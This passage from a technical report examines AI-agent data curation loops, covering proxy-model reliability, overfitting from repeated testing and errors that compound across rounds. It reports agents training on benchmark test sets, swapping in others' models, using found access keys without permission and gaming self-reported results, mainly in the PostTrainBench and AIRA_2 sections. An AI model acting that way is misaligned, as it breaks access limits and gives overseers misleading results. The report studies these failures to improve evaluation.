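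A curation loop would probably do worse than 80%. The 25 corpora include very different collections, so a proxy can easily separate good ones from bad ones. But AutoData's proxy ranked programs that mostly choose similar documents from the same corpus. As Magnusson and colleagues explain, a test can rank two datasets reliably only if the difference between them exceeds the noise between training runs. Even at 1 billion parameters, accuracy on most of their benchmarks had a standard deviation of up to two points between runs on the same corpus.

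How well proxies predict results also depends on the benchmark. They could predict ARC-Easy results with a tiny fraction of the target compute but needed far more for HellaSwag. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only proxies that predicted better than chance were partly trained versions of the target models. A loop that averages many benchmarks, as AutoData does with CORE, may therefore be mixing a few informative scores with several nearly random ones.

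Magnusson and colleagues got more information from a small model by recording the probability it gave to each correct answer instead of counting its correct answers. That probability can rise well before the model starts getting the question right. With this measure, predictions on two programming tests rose from roughly chance to about 80% correct, although predictions on two common mathematics tests did not improve. It also made results on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the target compute. AutoData might get a steadier signal from its 125-million-parameter proxy if it scored the CORE questions this way.

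These results bear on Mi and colleagues' doubts about small training runs. The late differences and reversals they saw between rule sets may come partly from the answer-letter format, which their evaluation seems to have required for MMLU. Magnusson and colleagues used the cloze format and found MMLU among the easiest benchmarks to predict.

Even a better test would leave some reversals, because one corpus can be better for small models and another for large ones, and a ranking at one size can't show where their performance curves will cross. The 80% accuracy suggests that such crossings are not very common among the 25 corpora, but Magnusson and colleagues often saw the curves cross and found it hard to separate real crossings from noise. Their largest models stopped at 100 billion tokens, so the study can't show what happens after several hundred billion. *AutoData* provides even less evidence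 on this, because its largest model trained on only 5.8 billion tokens.

Proxies may be less reliable for harder skills. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) argues that very small experiments tend to be inaccurate when the data mixture must also improve mathematics and programming, because the proxies have had too little training to show much ability in either.

### Training settings can change the winner

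Researchers usually train every proxy with the same settings, as AutoData does, so that only the data differ. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this comparison can mislead, because each dataset has its own best settings and developers will tune them before the final run.

They trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM and on a version of DCLM with more duplicates removed. The original corpus gave the better result at one ordinary learning rate (the size of the adjustments a model makes in each training step), but the deduplicated version did better at a slightly higher rate. Whether a loop kept or removed the duplicates would therefore have depended on which of the two rates it used.

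A simplified account of one training step shows how this can happen. Let η be the learning rate, g the direction in which the training data push the model's error, and h the same for the validation data. The change in validation error is then approximately

−η(h · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg,

where H describes how sharply the validation error curves. The first term depends on how well the training data agree with the validation data. The second grows with the square of the learning rate, so at ordinary rates it can outweigh the first and reverse the ranking of two datasets.

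Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the proxy at a very low learning rate, at least 30 times lower than usual. The proxy learns very little, but its ranking of datasets becomes more reliable. Across 23 datasets, the rank correlation between the 125-million-parameter proxy and a separately tuned 1-billion-parameter model exceeded 0.95, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They ranked datasets by validation error, so the fix suits AutoData's bits per byte better than it suits CORE. It also hasn't been shown to work for models much larger than 1 billion parameters. Still, it would be easy to try on AutoData's two programs, to see whether the proxy then ranks higher the program that did better at 897 million parameters.

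### An agent that never sees the data

Fine-tuning needs so little data that a loop can use a proxy closer in size to the final model. *LLM-AutoDP* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used this to curate medical questions and answers without showing them to the agent, to protect patients' privacy. The prompt describes the task as "black-box mode" and states that the agent can't view the data or know in advance what is wrong with them.

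The agent directs four sets of operations, which the prompt calls teams: cleaning the data, generating new examples, rewriting existing ones and selecting the best. It decides which teams to use, each at most once, and in what order. This gives 64 possible pipelines, plus the option of leaving the data alone. For each pipeline the agent tries, the software processes a 20% sample of the data and fine-tunes a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the result. The agent then sees how much better or worse that model did than one trained on the unprocessed data. The search lasts at most five rounds.

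In one example, the agent began with four pipelines. Cleaning alone scored 0.03 above the unprocessed data, adding selection gave 0.02, adding generated examples gave 0.10, and adding rewriting gave 0.68. The agent learned from this that rewriting mattered most for this dataset, without reading any of the questions. It then tried cleaning, generation and rewriting in that order, which scored 0.75.

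Huang and colleagues then used the chosen pipelines to fine-tune three larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and had GPT-4 compare their answers with those of models trained on unprocessed data. On the four medical datasets that the agent chose to process, the models trained on processed data won 61% to 89% of the comparisons. The 1.5-billion-parameter proxy therefore seems good enough to detect that processing helps.

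It is less clear that the search improved on the much simpler policy of applying all four teams in a sensible order. When GPT-4 judged a fine-tuned Qwen model's answers on one set of medical dialogues, the agent's pipeline won 50% of comparisons against that policy and lost 41%. When Baichuan-M1, a medical model, judged the same comparison, the result was almost even, at 40% to 39%. On another dataset, Baichuan-M1 slightly favoured applying all four teams. The agent's pipeline had a clear advantage with both judges on only one of the larger datasets.

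Training a model also didn't remove the judge's preferences from the results. The rewriting team improves the accuracy, fluency and conciseness of the training answers, and the final judges were told to assess those same qualities plus safety. A model fine-tuned on rewritten answers will tend to imitate their style, and a judge may reward it for that even if its medical knowledge is no better. A test with known correct answers would have helped to separate improvements in medical knowledge from improvements in style.

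Huang and colleagues also compared their loop with an agent that proposed several pipelines in a single round and kept the best. The loop usually did better, by 77% to 20% in one comparison, but the two were close on the dataset that needed no processing. This suggests that feedback can help even when it is only a few numbers, although the loop may also have benefited from trying more pipelines.

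### Agents that refine what already works

*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* introduces Curation-Bench, a test in which ordinary coding agents choose training data and the software fine-tunes the target model itself, rather than a proxy, on every choice. In the main task, an agent selects 10,000 examples from a collection of 665,000 about images. The software trains a 7-billion-parameter model on them and returns its scores on eight benchmarks, and the agent tries again. The agent can't change the model, the training settings or the tests.

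The agents were reliable at running this loop, with fewer than ten crashes of their own making in over 500 rounds. They also got good results within ten rounds:

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8 |
| 10,000 random examples | 31.9 |
| 10,000 examples chosen by Kimi K2.5 | 32.8 |
| 10,000 examples chosen by Qwen3.5 | 33.2 |
| 10,000 examples from the ARDS selection | 33.2 |
| 10,000 examples chosen by Codex with GPT-5.4 | 33.3 |
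| 10,000 examples from the ICONS selection | 33.3 |
| 10,000 examples chosen by LESS | 33.6 |
| 10,000 examples chosen by Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 33.7 |
| All 665,000 examples | 37.1 |

ARDS, ICONS and LESS are published methods for selecting data. The ARDS and ICONS results come from random samples of larger sets those methods had chosen, so they may understate what the methods could do with a budget of 10,000. LESS is a fairer comparison. It estimates how much each example would help on the target tasks, and its selection used about as much compute as ten rounds of the agent's loop. Claude Code roughly matched LESS, but the agent scores are the best of ten attempts on the same eight benchmarks, which inflates them somewhat.

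Claude Code did better on a separate task, filtering image-and-caption pairs to pretrain a small vision model from scratch. The model trained on its selection averaged 0.166 over 38 tests, compared with 0.147 for the strongest existing filter and 0.125 for a random half of the data. The margin was larger than any in the fine-tuning task, perhaps because the raw web pairs contained more bad data to remove.

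The agents were much less inventive than these results might suggest. In one session, Claude Code first balanced the examples across their sources, which scored 33.06. It then tried the longest responses, which scored lower, and spent nearly all its remaining attempts changing how many examples came from each source. The last change raised the score from 33.70 to 33.74, a gain much smaller than the standard deviation of 0.3 among the scores of random selections. Codex spent some of its attempts on new random seeds for a selection it already had.

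AutoData's agents behaved similarly. When Weco sorted their programs by selection method, 91% of GPT-5.5's used small tournaments like the one described above, and 87.5% of Claude's and of Gemini's used fixed quotas for different kinds of document. A 200-step search can therefore try far fewer different approaches than its length suggests.

Telling the agents about other methods didn't help much. A list of possible strategies raised the share of Claude Code's attempts that tried a new kind of method from 27% to 43%, but its best score stayed at 34.0. Requiring evidence for every change made the attempts better justified but the results worse, with an average best score of 32.9.

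The most successful instructions required the agent to adapt a method from a published paper in every round. The share of attempts that tried something new rose to 67%, and one session reached 34.9. In that session, the agent chose examples that the model found difficult but removed the hardest, which were likely to be incoherent. Its selection beat ARDS and ICONS selections ten times as large. But the average over three sessions rose only from 33.7 to 34.0. Requiring bolder attempts also made the outcome less predictable, with the weakest session reaching just 32.6.

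## Overfitting through repeated testing

When a loop tries many rule sets and keeps the one with the highest score, that score is usually higher than the rule set's true quality warrants. This happens even when the scoring is fair and the agents never see the scores. The error can become much larger if the agents see the scores and design each new attempt around earlier results.

### Why the highest score is too high

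The earlier estimate that the best of 30 equally good rule sets would look about 0.4 points too good is based on an assumed standard deviation of 1.5 points per pair. The average rating over 50 pairs then has a standard error of 1.5/√50 = 0.21 points. The highest of 30 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, so the best rule set would look about 2.04 × 0.21 = 0.43 points too good.

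Rating four times as many pairs would halve the error. Running fewer rounds wouldn't help as much, since the winner of 10 rule sets would still look 0.33 points too good.

Real rule sets do differ. Let τ be the standard deviation of their true quality and σ the standard error of each score. If both kinds of variation are roughly normal, the winner's score will be about 2.04 × √(τ² + σ²) above the average of all 30. Only a share of that lead is real:

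τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²).

The following figures are new calculations for 30 rule sets with σ = 0.21.

| Spread of true quality (τ) | Winner's apparent lead | Winner's real lead | Overstatement | Real lead of the best rule set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.94 | 0.17 | 1.02 |

When the real differences between rule sets are larger, the overstatement shrinks and picking the highest score helps more. In the middle row, the reported gain would be 0.60 and the real gain 0.28, which is still better than picking a rule set at random.

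A loop could correct the winner's lead with the same formula, by estimating τ² as the variance of its 30 scores minus σ² and then multiplying the lead by the share of it that is real. This makes the reported gain more accurate but doesn't change which rule set wins. The correction also treats the rule sets as independent, but DataEvolve's designer writes most of them by revising an earlier one.

### A lucky rule set can stay on top

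DataEvolve's designer always revises the highest-scoring rule set, and Mi and colleagues describe no step that rescores it. Each revision therefore has to beat a score that the rule set it revises got in an earlier round, possibly by luck.

Suppose luck has raised the parent's score by two standard errors, or 0.42 points. A revision of equal quality then has a 2% chance of outscoring it, and even a revision that is truly 0.2 points better has only a 15% chance. If the judge rated the parent again on 50 new pairs alongside the better revision, the revision would score higher about 75% of the time.

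Chance alone can also make the loop appear to improve. If all 30 rule sets were equally good, the loop would still record about four "best so far" scores, counting the first, and half the time it would find no new best after round 15. A chart of the best score would climb and then level off, much as it would if the search had worked and converged.

DataEvolve draws new documents each round, so a revision's score at least doesn't benefit from its parent's chance fit to a particular batch. In a loop with a fixed test, a change that happens to suit the test questions will raise the score of every later version that contains it.

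### AutoData's comparison of features

*AutoData* measures every program's bits per byte on the same reserved part of ClimbMix. In one experiment, Weco limited GPT-5.5 to different parts of the feature bank to see which features helped. The programs chose from the part of the corpus that Gemini had annotated.

| Features available | Best bits per byte found | Standard deviations better than random |
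|---|---|---|
| Length and variety of wording | 0.95043 | 1.8 |
| Perplexity | 0.95037 | 1.9 |
| Topic and format | 0.95041 | 1.8 |
| Gemini's counts of errors and reasoning steps | 0.95021 | 2.1 |
| All eight | 0.95048 | 1.7 |

Random selection scored 0.95181, with a standard deviation of 0.00077. *AutoData* concludes that Gemini's annotations help and that the cheaper features alone are enough for a good search.

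However, each figure in the table is the best result of a search. If no program were better than random selection, the best of 20 would still score about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean by luck, and the best of 200 about 2.7. *AutoData* doesn't state how many programs each search tried.

It also doesn't explain whether 0.00077 is the variation between single training runs or between averages of several, or whether it includes different random draws of documents. The main search averaged four training runs per program. If these searches did the same and 0.00077 describes single runs, luck would account for only half as much, or about 1.4 standard deviations for the best of 200. All five results would then be better than luck alone would normally produce.

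The ranking of the features is even weaker evidence. The search with all eight features came last, even though it could have used the annotations too. Its best program was 0.00027 worse than the best from the annotation-only search, about a third of the stated standard deviation. A difference this small could easily be luck, though more features may also make the search harder.

The main search found stronger evidence for its bits-per-byte program, which scored 5.6 standard deviations better than random selection. That program kept its small lead when Weco trained new models of the same size. The CORE program led by 7.3 standard deviations during the search, but in the later comparison its lead of 0.0101 was smaller than the standard deviation of 0.0125 among the random-selection runs. The two standard deviations may not measure the same thing, but a true lead of seven standard deviations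 should have been easy to detect again.

### When each test shapes the next attempt

So far, luck has only affected which attempt wins. An agent that sees the scores can also build the luck into its next attempt.

If 200 models guess at random on a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the best of them will score about 54%. Suppose an agent sees all 200 scores, reverses the answers of every model that scored below 50%, and then has the 200 models vote on each question. Each model is now slightly better than chance on these questions, and the vote combines these small advantages. By a calculation made for this report, the combined model would score about 64% on the test but 50% on new questions.

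A curation agent does something similar when it merges several changes that each raised the score a little. Some of those gains were due to chance, and they add up in the merged version's score.

Dwork and colleagues worked out the theory of such *adaptive reuse* in 2015. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, restate one result in a form that suits AI agents. Suppose a search can end in at most N different models, depending on what the agent learns from a test of n examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured error of every one of those models differs from its true error by no more than

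√( ln(2N/δ) ÷ 2n ).

If an agent writes down 200 candidates before seeing any results, N is 200. With 5,000 test examples and 95% confidence, the measured error is within 3 percentage points of the true error. If the agent learns after each attempt whether it improved on the best so far, 200 attempts allow up to 2²⁰⁰ sequences of answers, each of which could lead to a different final model. The margin of error rises to about 12 points. Numerical scores give the agent more information than a yes or no, so they allow even more possible final models.

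The formula gives a worst case. It shows how far wrong a reused test could be, not how far wrong it usually is.

### Why reuse often does less harm

In practice, repeated testing has often done little damage. Kaggle competitors can check their entries against a public leaderboard many times, while a separate private test decides the final ranking. Roelofs and colleagues studied such competitions in 2019, and Bertran and colleagues cite that study as evidence that gains on a heavily reused test mostly carry over to a new one.

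Bertran and colleagues suggest that this is because successful methods are simple to describe. A researcher may look at hundreds of scores but end up with a few familiar choices, such as a type of model and a training schedule. A short description of those choices can hold little information about the quirks of a particular test.

The experiments used Claude agents on eight tasks, including image recognition and language modelling. One agent searched for a good training method using a validation set. Another summarised the winning method in at most 32 or 64 tokens, and a new agent tried to reproduce it from only that summary and the training data. The 32-token summaries largely preserved performance. In one language-modelling run, a method with about 30 non-standard choices still worked when its summary was cut to 16 tokens and failed only at 8.

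This is moderately reassuring for curation loops. A set of a dozen instructions, or a program that scores documents by length and variety of wording, is longer than 32 tokens but still short. A list of individually chosen training examples could hold far more information about the test. The experiments also kept the training data fixed and searched over training methods, so they don't directly show how data curation behaves.

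The agents overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation result by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on data outside the loop. Short summaries no longer reproduced those gains.

Research agents can also score lower because they choose the wrong final version. *MLE-bench* (2024) tests agents on 75 past Kaggle competitions and compares their results with human ones. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports an experiment by Toledo and colleagues (2025) in which choosing each agent's final submission by test score instead of validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. *AIRA_2* attributes the gap to agents gaming their self-reported results, and to using the same validation set to guide the search and pick the final submission.

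Some of that gap comes from luck, because the highest test score among the submissions is partly luck and the same score decides the medal. So no realistic method of choosing could recover all 9 to 13 points. The result is also compatible with the Kaggle evidence, because when many entries have similar scores, a small error in choosing can lose a medal.

### Hugging Face's vision-language run

In August 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, published an unusually detailed account of a curation loop. Claude Code with Opus 5 had a budget of 11,000 GPU-hours to find better training data for a 2-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. It worked mainly with FineVision, Hugging Face's own collection of 24.2 million samples from 185 sources. Five researchers had spent months and more than 200,000 GPU-hours building that collection and improving its mixture.

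The agent could filter samples, change how much data came from each source, set the order of training stages, repeat data, import other datasets or have a model write new questions. It could not change the model, the training code or the tests. Each training run took about 38 hours on eight GPUs, so the software started a new agent session whenever a job ended. The agents kept a shared logbook because each new session started with no memory of the previous one.

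The agent trained 19 models, and another seven runs failed. The average score on ten benchmarks rose from 58.8% with Hugging Face's own mixture to 62.8% with the agent's best mixture, which scored higher on all ten.

Luck alone probably doesn't explain a gain of that size. The best of 19 equally good runs would be expected to lead by 1.84 standard deviations, so a 4-point lead would require the ten-benchmark average to vary by about 2.2 points between runs. One of the noisiest benchmarks varied by about 4 points from one checkpoint (a saved version of the model) to the next. If all ten varied that much independently, their average would vary by only about 1.3 points. But each mixture had only one training run, so the true variation between runs is unknown.

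#### A score that kept changing

The ten benchmarks produce 19 separate scores, and Hugging Face deliberately left the agent to decide how to combine them. It changed its method several times:

| After experiment | Scores combined | Training steps averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | All 19 | One checkpoint |
| 4 | 11 | 12,000 to 16,000 |
| 5 and 6 | 11 | 13,000 to 16,000 |
| 7 | 11 | 14,000 to 16,000 |
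| 11 and 12 | 11 | 13,000 to 16,000 |
| 13 to 19 | 11 | 14,000 to 16,000 |

The early changes to the scoring method were improvements, because the first method gave 37% of the total weight to one benchmark, MMStar, which contributes seven of the 19 scores. But each change made after the results are known gives the agent another chance to pick a winner, even if it has a good reason for the change.

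Experiment 11 was best by the agent's final method, which divides each of 11 scores by the baseline's score and averages the ratios over the last three checkpoints. Hugging Face took a plain average of the ten benchmarks at a single checkpoint and found that experiment 5 was best. The agent's method counts one benchmark twice and gives more weight to gains on tests where the baseline did badly. Both methods are reasonable, so their disagreement suggests that the run found several mixtures better than the baseline but didn't establish which was best.

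#### Noise between checkpoints

The agent changed its averaging partly because it had measured how much scores moved during training. On four of the benchmarks, scores differed among seven mixtures about as much as they changed within a single run between steps 12,000 and 16,000. Earlier conclusions based on one checkpoint were therefore unreliable.

On ScienceQA, a set of school questions, the variation between checkpoints was about five times what the limited number of questions would explain. The model was changing between checkpoints, so asking more questions would not have fixed this. The agent averaged three checkpoints, which would cut the noise by a factor of √3 if their errors were independent. Neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training, so the real reduction was probably smaller. Averaging them also can't show how much the result would change with another random seed.

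#### Three days lost to a grader

ScienceQA caused a bigger problem. The agent noticed that many answers marked wrong began with the correct letter, and it suspected that the explanation after the letter was the reason. It tried to fix this by changing the training data. In one experiment, it placed sources with mostly short answers at the end of training. In another, it moved from 85% long-answer data to 85% short-answer data.

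The results stayed confusing for three days, until the agent read the grading code. The grader accepted a bare "B" and also "B" followed by a full stop and an explanation, but it rejected "B" followed by a blank line and an explanation. Hugging Face corrected the grader and scored every run again:

| ScienceQA grading | Baseline | Experiment 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.2% | 64.6% |
| Corrected | 76.0% | 77.6% |

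Experiment 5 seemed to have made the model worse at school science when the original grader was used, but regrading with the corrected one showed that it had made the model slightly better. The grader's error may also have caused some of the noise on ScienceQA, since a small change in how the model formatted its answers could switch many of them from being marked right to being marked wrong.

The agent found a similar fault in two document-reading benchmarks, where an answer of "4." received half the credit of "4". Experiment 11 still won by the agent's measure after the corrections, and it used the long-then-short ordering that the agent had devised because of the faulty grader. The ordering may have been useful anyway, as several of the benchmarks reward short answers. But it shows how a measurement error can keep affecting the training data even after someone fixes the error.

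#### Reading the test

The agent also studied the test questions. It had assumed that MME Perception tested basic vision, so it had kept plenty of captions and general questions about images in the mixture to protect the model's score. After reading all 2,114 questions, it found that 83.5% were about recognising people, places and artworks or reading text. In its next mixture, it cut general image questions from 22% to 12% and captions from 11% to 5%. One source that teaches models to recognise ordinary objects fell from 7.9% to 0.85%.

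This was a sensible way to raise the score, but it fitted the data to the way one test measures perception. A user who wants the model to recognise everyday objects might prefer the old mixture. The run had no held-out benchmarks that could have detected a loss in that ability, because the final result came from the same ten benchmarks that guided the agent.

### Test questions in the training data

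Contamination is a more direct way to fit a test. Hugging Face guarded against it by removing about 167,000 samples that contained an image very similar to one in the benchmarks. The check didn't compare text. More than half of ScienceQA's 4,241 test questions have no image, so it couldn't have found copies of them in the training data.

Nothing suggests that such copies produced the 4-point gain, and the baseline used data from the same decontaminated collection. But the comparison could still be unfair, because the loop changes how much of each source the model trains on. If one source contains test questions, a mixture with more of that source will tend to score higher, and the loop will favour it even if the agent doesn't know about the leak. If that source grows from 1% of the mixture to 5%, the model sees the leaked questions five times as often.

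Copies of benchmark questions are hard to find in training data because they may be reworded or translated. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two NVIDIA models, describes a search that shortlisted training samples similar to benchmark questions and then had a language model judge each possible match. The 20,671 samples it removed were only about 0.09% of the post-training data, but they matched 1,808 questions, or 6% of the total across 30 benchmarks. The report notes that contamination can even make the final model worse, because developers use the same benchmarks to decide which checkpoint to keep.

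#### PostTrainBench's rules

Some agents have trained models directly on test questions. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a pretrained model, one target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on a single GPU. The agents found or made their own training data and could use any method, but they were not allowed to train on the benchmark's test data, alter the test software or submit a different model.

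A language-model judge looks for contamination and swapped models, and any run it flags receives the score of the original, untrained model. Agents therefore gain nothing from cheating that the judge detects. But the results also depend on the judge's accuracy, since a missed case inflates an agent's average and a false alarm discards an honest run's score.

The rules were needed, since Rank and colleagues saw agents train on the test set, download models that other developers had already fine-tuned, and use access keys they had found to generate data without permission. Other agents took precautions. For example, while training a model for HumanEval, a programming benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a filter that rejected training examples containing any of more than 70 function names from the test.

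That filter doesn't protect against repeated testing. In the same run, the agent tested one version of its model on 150 HumanEval problems and got 28.7%, then retrained it and got 37.3% on 150 problems. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the agent was using most of the test that would decide its score to guide its work. Two attempts are unlikely to cause much overfitting, but a longer search could fit the test closely without training on any of its questions.

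### Results on questions the agents never saw

*ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) separates the feedback from the final test. Its agents search online for fine-tuning data and try to improve a model in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and programming at once. After each of five rounds, an agent sees the model's scores and wrong answers on one set of questions. The reported result comes from a different set that the agent never sees. The software also rejects any training example that shares 13 consecutive tokens with a question from either set, although a reworded copy could still get through.

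In four of the five subjects, the unseen questions come from the same benchmark as the visible ones. Only programming uses a separate benchmark for the final result. In the other four, the test can show whether an agent has fitted particular questions, but it is less able to detect whether the agent has fitted the benchmark's style.

For each agent, Wang and colleagues chose the round with the best visible scores and tested that round's model on the unseen questions. Averaged over three base models and five subjects, Claude Code with Opus 5 gained 2.3 points, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol gained 0.6, and CheetahClaw with a DeepSeek model lost 0.3. These differences are small, but choosing the round by its visible scores did not inflate them, because the agents' feedback came from other questions.

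The largest gain, in which Claude Code raised Ministral-3-3B's medical score from 23.7% to 38.5%, also needs some discounting because the original model often failed to finish with an answer letter. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the model learning the answer format, a skill that carries over to unseen questions.

#### Choosing a round

In seven of the nine combinations of agent and base model, the round with the best visible scores came before the last one. Comparing the models from those two rounds on unseen questions, once per subject in each combination, gives 35 comparisons. The final model did worse in 24 of them. If the visible scores were useless for choosing a model, it would be expected to do worse in about half. The scores therefore seem to have been useful for choosing better models, though the subjects within a run aren't independent.

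Wang and colleagues also compared the chosen model with the best result from any round in each subject. The chosen model scored lower in 43 of 45 cases, by an average of 2 points. They attribute this gap to having to deliver one model for all five subjects, but the best of five scores is partly due to luck. If all five rounds were equally good and their scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, the best would still be expected to beat the average by 2 points. Repeated runs on one of the base models mostly varied by 1 to 3 points, so luck could explain much of the gap.

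The agents usually made the models worse at mathematics. Overfitting is a poor explanation, because the agents could see mathematics scores after every round. In one run, before it had any results, Claude Code chose short worked solutions so that more would fit within its token limit. The model had previously reasoned at length, but it then gave shorter answers and lost 20.1 points. Using this feedback, the agent switched to long solutions in the next round and recovered the loss.

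#### Reading the data

Wang and colleagues also tried letting a person decide which of the examples an agent had found should go into training. These averages across the five subjects are new calculations from the published scores on unseen questions:

| Base model | Before training | Best agent | Person choosing the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2 | 46.9 | 46.5 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 26.9 | 32.2 | 39.1 |
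| Olmo-3-7B | 38.5 | 38.7 | 39.7 |

The person did much better on Ministral, slightly better on another model and slightly worse on the third. Most of the lead on Ministral came from mathematics, where the person's choices raised its score from 38.9% to 65.7%. The same choices lowered its science score from 27.7% to 19.7%, so human review didn't prevent a loss in another subject.

The person reviewed the examples before choosing them. The agents mostly relied on short previews, dataset descriptions and test scores. In 49 of the 50 rounds that Wang and colleagues logged, the agent didn't open any training example in full.

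## How errors build up from round to round

An agent that doesn't read its data is unlikely to notice its earlier mistakes, and later rounds may build on them. For example, a designer can revise a rule set that already contains a bad rule, or a cleaner can edit text that a model has already edited. Developers can also train the next cleaner on text that the last one cleaned.

| What carries the error forward | Where it happens | What would interrupt it |
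|---|---|---|
| Rules | DataEvolve, CurateEvo, Hugging Face's vision-language run | Testing the rule set without the suspect rule |
| Edited text | LLM-AutoDP, the conference-talk system that Shin and Kim tested | Going back to the original text |
| A model trained on edited text | None of the loops described so far, but possible from one generation of models to the next | Training on original text as well |

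DataEvolve carries only rules from one round to the next. Each round cleans newly drawn raw pages, and the final pass applies the winning rule set to the raw corpus once. The same four OpenAI models fill the roles throughout.

### Why bad rules are hard to remove

Mi and colleagues' prompts encourage the designer to add rules. The designer must address the problems in the issue list and is warned, "Don't discard effective strategies". The judge must identify known problems that the rule set misses, and the two examples of useful suggestions in its prompt are adding an instruction and clarifying one. Neither agent is asked to check whether an existing instruction does more harm than good. The designer can still drop an instruction, since it writes out the whole rule set each time and must also keep the wording concise.

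The two published rule sets have only 11 and 12 instructions, so the designer didn't simply add one per round. But the first mathematics instruction lists 12 kinds of web clutter, from cookie banners to feed metadata, and the second covers marketing material that the first already mentions. Mi and colleagues don't publish the intermediate versions, so readers can't check how often an instruction disappeared.

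Suppose an early medical rule set has the cleaner delete any line that contains only a few words and a number. This removes harmless clutter such as view counts from one page in five, but it ruins one page in 50 by removing a list of doses.

The designer will probably keep this instruction unless it learns of the damage. A sample of 50 pairs has a 64% chance of including a ruined page. The judge then has to notice the damage and trace it to the instruction. If the judge misses the damage when it scores the best rule set, the designer can learn about it only from the issue list.

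Even if the designer removes the instruction, its revision may score lower than the old rule set. If a ruined page gets a 2 instead of a 9, removing the instruction raises the average rating by 0.14. But clutter returns to 20% of pages, and if the judge takes one point off each, that lowers the average by 0.20. The harmful rule set would then have the higher expected score, even with a perfectly observant judge and an unlimited sample. If the judge ignored the clutter, the better revision could still score below the old rule set, because the old score was partly luck.

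A more direct test would be to clean the same pages with the full rule set and then with each instruction left out in turn. For 12 instructions and 500 pages, the cleaner would process 6,500 documents, less than half of the 15,000 it already processes for each category. The judge would need to read only the pages that changed noticeably. Overlapping instructions would have to be left out together. In the printed medical rule set, for example, one instruction removes bylines and another removes institutional bylines, so leaving out only one might change very little.

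*MOSCOPT* (2026), a method for improving the written instructions that agents follow, has an explicit operation for deleting text. Its prompts also list recently rejected edits with their effects on the score. In one example, an instruction to retry after a timeout lowered the score from 72.1 to 69.8. Such a list would help DataEvolve's designer avoid repeating a bad revision, but it wouldn't identify a bad rule the loop had already accepted.

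Scoring with a trained model doesn't prevent errors from carrying over in this way. CurateEvo undoes a round that brings no improvement, but this removes a bad change only if the harm shows up on the development set. In Hugging Face's run, the agent put short answers at the end of training because of a faulty grader, and the winning mixture still used that order after the researchers had fixed the grader.

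### Editing the same text repeatedly

Some pipelines send the same text through a model several times. LLM-AutoDP can clean a medical answer and then rewrite it. The system that Shin and Kim tested can correct a transcript, turn it into questions and answers, and then reword those. If the first step changes a number, the later steps may treat the wrong number as part of the source.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how such damage builds up. It tested 19 models on its own benchmark, DELEGATE-52, which covers 52 professional fields, from accounting to music notation.

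Each task consists of an edit and its reverse. For example, a model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense. Then, in a new session with no memory of the first, the same model merges the files back into one list in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original document, so the researchers don't need a correct answer for the intermediate step. They repeated this for ten round trips, or 20 edits, using several different tasks for each document.

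A program written for each field then compared the result with the original. For recipes, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kilograms doesn't. A 25% loss is therefore a quarter of this score, not necessarily a quarter of the words.

In the table, a severe failure is a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip.

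| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.1 | 25.0 | 19.2 | 92.9% |

The first three were among the strongest models available in April 2026, when the study appeared. On average, they lost about 25% of the score over 20 edits, equivalent to a steady loss of 1.4% per edit (0.986²⁰ ≈ 0.75).

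The actual losses were much less even. Severe failures accounted for 81% to 86% of the damage by these three models, and most of Gemini's runs had none. If a few pages lose a third of their content at once, most of a sample will look perfect, and its average loss will depend on how many of the badly damaged pages happen to be in it. A uniform loss of 1.4% per edit would instead leave a little damage on every page.

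The damage also slowed. A steady loss would have left 97.2% after two edits, but the three models averaged 95.1%. In the last two edits, they lost only 0.6 points. One likely reason is that most documents had fewer than ten tasks, so later round trips repeated earlier ones.

Laban and colleagues tested the effect of repetition separately. GPT 5.4 had a final score of 87.1 when it repeated one task ten times and 66.9 when the tasks varied. The gap for three older GPT models was 18 to 23 points. By analogy, cleaning a page twice with the same rules may be less risky than cleaning, expanding and rewording it in separate steps.

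Stronger models also made errors that are harder to spot. Missing content accounted for over 70% of the damage by GPT-4o and GPT 5 Nano, but for 22% to 27% of the damage by the two Claude models. The rest of the damage was content that was present but wrong, which a check of document length wouldn't detect.

A language-model judge wouldn't reliably detect it either. When Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 rate how intact documents were, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.63 with their programs' scores. For documents close to their original length, the correlation fell to 0.47. The judges they tested tended to overrate damaged documents that looked much like the originals.

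### What DELEGATE-52 implies for data cleaning

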